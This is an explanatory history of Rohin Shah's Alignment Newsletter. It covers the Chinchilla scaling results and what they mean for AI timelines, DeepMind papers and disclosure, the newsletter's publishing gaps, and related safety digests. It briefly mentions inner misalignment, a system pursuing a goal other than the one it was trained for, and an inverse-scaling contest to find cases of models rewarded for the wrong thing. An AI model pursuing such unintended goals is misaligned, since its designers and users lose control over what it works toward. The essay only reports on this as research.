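Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* in three ways. In the one Shah liked best, they chose several computation budgets and trained models of different sizes for each, giving the smaller models more data so that the total computation stayed the same. For each budget, they plotted the models' error against their size and fitted a parabola, whose lowest point gave the best size. A curve through the best sizes gave *a* = 0.49. The other methods gave 0.5 and 0.46, and Shah rounded to 0.5. The earlier scaling laws had put *a* at 0.74.

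The gap between these estimates grows with the budget. The tenfold figures in the table are Shah's, and the thousandfold ones follow from the same formulas.

| Increase in computation | Parameters, *a* = 0.74 | Data, *a* = 0.74 | Parameters, *a* = 0.5 | Data, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.5 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 166 times | 6 times | 32 times | 32 times |

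Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by building Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and four times its training data. The two models took the same amount of computation to train, but Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a wide range of measures and needed less computation to run.

Developers adopted the result, and according to *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023), models after Chinchilla increased size and data in equal proportion. A later replication, *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that one of the three estimates, 0.46, disagreed with the other two and came from a curve that fitted the data badly. The replication did not target the method Shah preferred.

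The issue exists in two versions that contradict each other on the main finding. The notes to the Alignment Newsletter Podcast describe existing models as "significantly overtrained", while the forum text has "undertrained". The forum text is right, because the older models were trained on too little data for their size. Shah corrected his mistake in the post after a reader asked about it, but the podcast notes still have the wrong word. Another reader had defended the original wording, arguing that too little training per parameter is the same as too much per piece of data, but Shah said he had meant "undertrained".

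In this field, "overtrained" can describe a small model trained on more data than the formula recommends. A commenter on *Large language models aren't trained enough* uses the word this way when arguing about how to get the best model that is still cheap to run.

### Two readings for AI timelines

In his opinion on Chinchilla, Shah thought that people extrapolating from recent progress should shorten their timelines, or estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Developers could now get better models from the same computation, so AI should arrive sooner than these people had expected, unless they had already assumed an even bigger improvement.

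By contrast, Chinchilla could imply longer timelines under the biological anchors method, which starts from a guess at how many parameters a transformative model needs and calculates the computation required to train it. Under the old estimate, a model with ten times the parameters needed about 22 times the computation (10^(1/0.74)). Under Chinchilla's, it needs 100 times (10^(1/0.5)), which makes the forecast for transformative AI later if nothing else in the calculation changes. A forecaster might also lower the guess at the number of parameters, but Shah didn't think Chinchilla gave much reason to do that. He therefore thought longer timelines might be the right conclusion for people using this method.

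One reader took the opposite view, arguing that if language models had been trained on too little data, human brains probably had been too, so a well-trained AI system could match a person with far fewer parameters than the brain has. Shah thought this was another reasonable way to update. He objected that brains may learn more efficiently than machines, but he also gave an argument in the reader's favour. A childhood twice as long gives an animal many more chances to die before it reproduces, which is plausibly a greater disadvantage than having to feed a brain twice the size. Evolution might therefore have favoured large brains with too little training.

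### DeepMind's papers in Shah's newsletter

All five research papers in AN #173 came from DeepMind. Three were Gopher, Chinchilla and the reinforcement learning paper. The other two were a survey of the risks of language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and a paper on Retro, a model that looks up passages in a text database as it writes. The issue also advertised jobs at DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations.

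The issue is titled "Recent language model results from DeepMind", and issues since late 2020 had routinely carried a notice that Shah worked at DeepMind and was giving his personal views. But he didn't mention in any of the five entries that he and the researchers had the same employer, and he didn't explain why he had picked only DeepMind papers.

Shah wrote opinions on only two of these papers. On Chinchilla, he discussed timelines but didn't judge the quality of the work. He praised the reinforcement learning paper, in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know and learns to follow an expert that knows the order. He liked how carefully the researchers had identified what made this work, such as removing the expert partway through some training sessions so that the agent couldn't always rely on it. He was more cautious about Retro. With 7 billion parameters,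 it often matched or beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher at predicting text, but he noted that looking things up was particularly likely to help with this task.

His earlier coverage of DeepMind wasn't always favourable either. In AN #141 he summarised a paper in which Marcus Hutter, also of DeepMind, tried to explain scaling laws with a program that only memorises examples. Shah found it less convincing than a paper on the same question from the week before, because he thought memorisation was too crude a model of a neural network.

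The known comments on AN #173 are about a wrong word and about timelines, and no reader is known to have complained about its choice of papers. Elsewhere, the post *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* applauds DeepMind for avoiding hype but regrets that it published Chinchilla, on the grounds that such research makes AI more capable before anyone knows how to align it. That objection is to DeepMind's decision to publish, which came before Shah's summary.

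## From weekly issues to the last one in July 2022

Shah published the newsletter almost weekly for about nine months after he joined DeepMind. It slowed to roughly one issue every two weeks in the autumn of 2021, and only three issues came out in 2022, the last in July.

The dates in the table come from the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, the audio version by Robert Miles. They can differ by a few days from the dates of the written issues. For example, AN #145 has an audio date of 7 April 2021 but was posted on the forum on 9 April. Each row runs from one issue to a later one.

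| Issues | Audio dates | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| #120 to #125 | 7 October to 11 November 2020 | 7 days |
| #125 to #151 | 11 November 2020 to 19 May 2021 | 7.3 days |
| #151 to #152 | 19 May to 16 June 2021 | 28 days |
| #152 to #162 | 16 June to 27 August 2021 | 7.2 days |
| #162 to #170 | 27 August to 8 December 2021 | 13 days |
| #170 to #171 | 8 December 2021 to 23 January 2022 | 46 days |
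| #171 to #172 | 23 January to 5 July 2022 | 163 days |
| #172 to #173 | 5 July to 21 July 2022 | 16 days |

AN #125 is the earliest issue known to mention Shah's new job. He skipped the following week, then published every week until 19 May 2021. He continued through the holidays, with issues dated 24 December (AN #130), 31 December (AN #131) and 6 January (AN #132). The new job may have caused the missed issue in November, but it had no lasting effect on the newsletter's pace.

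Shah isn't known to have explained the four-week gap after AN #151. Weekly issues resumed in June, though the dates became less regular. From AN #120 to #151, 25 of the 32 recordings came out on a Wednesday, the newsletter's usual day. From AN #152 to #162, only three of the 11 did, and five came out on a Friday. Shah may have started running late, but it is just as possible that Miles did.

### The fortnightly summer of 2019

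The newsletter had slowed down once before, and Shah had forgotten about it. It was strictly weekly at first. On Shah's LessWrong index page, AN #16 is dated 23 July 2018, exactly fifteen weeks after AN #1. When he looked back in April 2021, he was puzzled to be only at #145, because three years of weekly issues should have taken him to #157. He remembered skipping a couple of weeks, but twelve seemed like too many.

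Shah then discovered that he had published only every other week in the summer of 2019. "I had no memory of this," he wrote. In his call for contributors that August, he had told applicants that they would probably be "causally responsible for getting back to weekly newsletters", and he thought this had turned out to be true.

The audio dates show that the move to DeepMind had little to do with the twelve missing issues. A weekly newsletter that began on 9 April 2018 would have reached #131 by 7 October 2020, when AN #120 came out, so eleven issues were already missing by then. Shah skipped the twelfth in November.

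### Fewer issues in the autumn of 2021

The second slowdown began in September 2021 and was uneven. AN #163 came out on 8 September, and AN #164 and #165 followed within a month. According to Apple's listing of the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, AN #166 appeared on 8 October and AN #167 on 20 October. AN #168 followed eight days later, and AN #169 came out 27 days after that.

Shah didn't make up for publishing less often by writing longer issues. The recordings, a rough guide to issue length, averaged 16 minutes from AN #125 to #151, about 16 and a half from AN #152 to #162, and 16 for the six issues from that autumn with known running times. Readers were getting a little over half as much each month as they had in the summer.

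The issues were no less ambitious. AN #166 opens with a long summary of a series by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who argued that this could be the most important century in history. His argument depends partly on the idea that AI could soon automate science and make the economy grow far faster than it does now. Many people find that too extraordinary to believe, and Karnofsky replied that the alternatives are extraordinary too.

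Suppose humanity eventually spreads through the galaxy but needs 100,000 years to become capable of it. Life is billions of years old and could last for billions more, so people alive today would still be living in the most important 100,000-year period out of tens of thousands. Someone could avoid this conclusion by denying that humanity will ever spread through the galaxy, but being 99% sure of that would require very confident beliefs about what will prevent it.

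Karnofsky then narrowed the period down with an argument about economic growth. At 2% a year, an economy doubles about every 35 years. In Shah's summary, 8,200 years of growth at that rate would require several economies the size of today's world economy for every atom in the universe. The current century is therefore one of fewer than 82 in which the economy can grow by 2% or more a year.

The figure in the summary is slightly off. Growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years multiplies the economy by about 3 × 10^70, but the observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10^80 atoms. Reaching one of today's economies per atom would take about 9,300 years, which hardly affects the argument.

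Shah especially liked this part because it doesn't rely on anything controversial about AI. He had been uneasy because claims about AGI tend to sound grand, but he felt much more comfortable with them afterwards.

A summary like this is still useful a few weeks late, but a notice with a deadline may not be. AN #168 gave readers more than ten weeks to apply to Open Philanthropy for up to $1 million to work on making deep learning systems safe. But AN #170, with an audio date of 8 December, advertised PhD places at a new laboratory, with a deadline of 9 December. AN #171 advertised a summer fellowship whose deadline, 23 January, was also the issue's audio date.

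### The gap after AN #171

AN #171 also announced prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Paul Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, had recently published a report on the problem. Shah recommended the contest to people who wanted to find out whether theoretical alignment research suited them, because he thought even someone with little background could get up to speed in tens of hours. He said he would try to summarise the report "next week, but no promises".

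The next issue took more than five months to arrive, and neither it nor AN #173 includes the summary.

In a TalkRL interview, probably from early 2022, Shah attributed the delay to having been too busy for the previous couple of months, but didn't say with what. He said the Alignment Newsletter was "supposed to be" weekly and that he intended to make it weekly again.

In the same interview he mentioned a DeepMind project on inner misalignment, which is when a system pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. He saw projects like this as a way to win over academics. He thought that blog posts and forums let alignment researchers move quickly, but that outsiders found it hard to tell which posts were worth reading, so someone had to turn the best ideas into rigorous papers with real examples. He was now doing this at DeepMind, which was a different job from summarising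 other people's work.

In July, Shah wrote in AN #172, titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", that he had been really busy and hadn't found time to write the newsletter. He said he had also been "a bit tired of writing it" and so lacked motivation. He intended to start again but didn't think he could commit to a weekly schedule, and said he would see how often he ended up publishing.

Shah's standard introduction had also changed. It described the Alignment Newsletter as "a weekly publication" in AN #94, from 2020, but only as "a publication" in AN #172.

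Shah's reasons in 2022 were much the same as in August 2019, when he recruited a team, but he didn't ask for contributors in either of the last two issues. With nobody else to produce an issue, the newsletter depended on whether he had the time and felt like writing it.

### Twelve notices

AN #172 contains twelve notices and no research summaries. Shah called it a list of everything he should have advertised "whose deadlines haven't already passed", so readers had presumably missed some opportunities during the gap. The recording lasts just under six minutes.

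Nine of the notices advertise jobs at university groups, at OpenAI, and at newer organisations such as the Fund for Alignment Research, which hired contractors to help academics with AI safety work. Of the other three, one is a survey of which resources people found most useful for keeping up with alignment research, and another offers $500 for a way of explaining the alignment problem to bright high school and college students.

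The longest notice is for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a $250,000 competition to find tasks at which language models get worse as they get bigger. Entrants only had to submit a dataset with at least 300 examples of the task, and didn't need to know how to program.

Shah gave two reasons why the competition mattered for alignment. If models that predict the next word better do worse at some task people care about, their training is rewarding the wrong thing, and each winning entry would be a concrete example of this. By collecting such examples, researchers might also learn how to detect misalignment in general.

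Readers seem to have been pleased to see the newsletter back. AN #172 has 54 points on LessWrong, where members vote on posts, though nobody commented on it. Only three of the other 172 issues have scored higher, all from before Shah's move. The issue's contents can hardly explain its high score, so people were probably voting for the newsletter's return.

AN #173 came out 16 days later. It was a normal issue, mostly about DeepMind's language models, with a nearly 17-minute recording and no hint that it would be the last.

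Shah isn't known to have announced an end to the newsletter, in that issue or later, so it seems to have lapsed. His index page on LessWrong stops at AN #173 but still describes the newsletter as weekly, as does the podcast's description on Apple. The EA Forum entry also called it weekly in May 2022, almost four months into the gap.

### Other digests

Shah had already begun sending readers elsewhere for experimental safety research. In AN #167, in October 2021, he recommended the first issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, Dan Hendrycks's monthly digest of such research in machine learning (ML). Shah wanted to know about these papers but didn't have time to read them all. He didn't work in those areas and often found it hard to summarise the papers or put them in context. Hendrycks had written many such papers, and Shah expected him to do a much better job. Shah told readers to subscribe because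 he wouldn't be linking to every issue.

Hendrycks wanted to reach machine learning researchers in general, whereas Shah chose articles for alignment researchers. Hendrycks explained his thinking in the same issue of Shah's newsletter, where he summarised *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his paper with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt.

The paper sorts safety problems into four groups:

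- **Robustness:** building models that can cope with attacks and very unusual events.
- **Monitoring:** detecting misuse and finding out what models can do that nobody expected.
- **Alignment:** getting models to pursue human values that are hard to specify.
- **External safety:** using machine learning to deal with dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

Hendrycks thought that more than a third of machine learning researchers should be working on safety. He expected to attract them with interesting problems and prestige more than with philosophical arguments about alignment. He and his co-authors left the term "AGI" out of the paper because many researchers would have stopped reading. The paper only hinted at existential risk, but Shah's readers also got a list of how each problem relates to it.

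The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, later started a more general newsletter for people without a technical background.

*Newsletters*, a topic page on the Alignment Forum by Multicore and Shah, called the Alignment Newsletter the most prolific newsletter on LessWrong in 2020. The page now also lists issues of the ML Safety Newsletter and a series of paper roundups by Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher. Pope labelled his first roundup "week 1". His fourth has a single theme, inductive biases, which are the tendencies that lead a network to learn one solution when several would fit its training data equally well.
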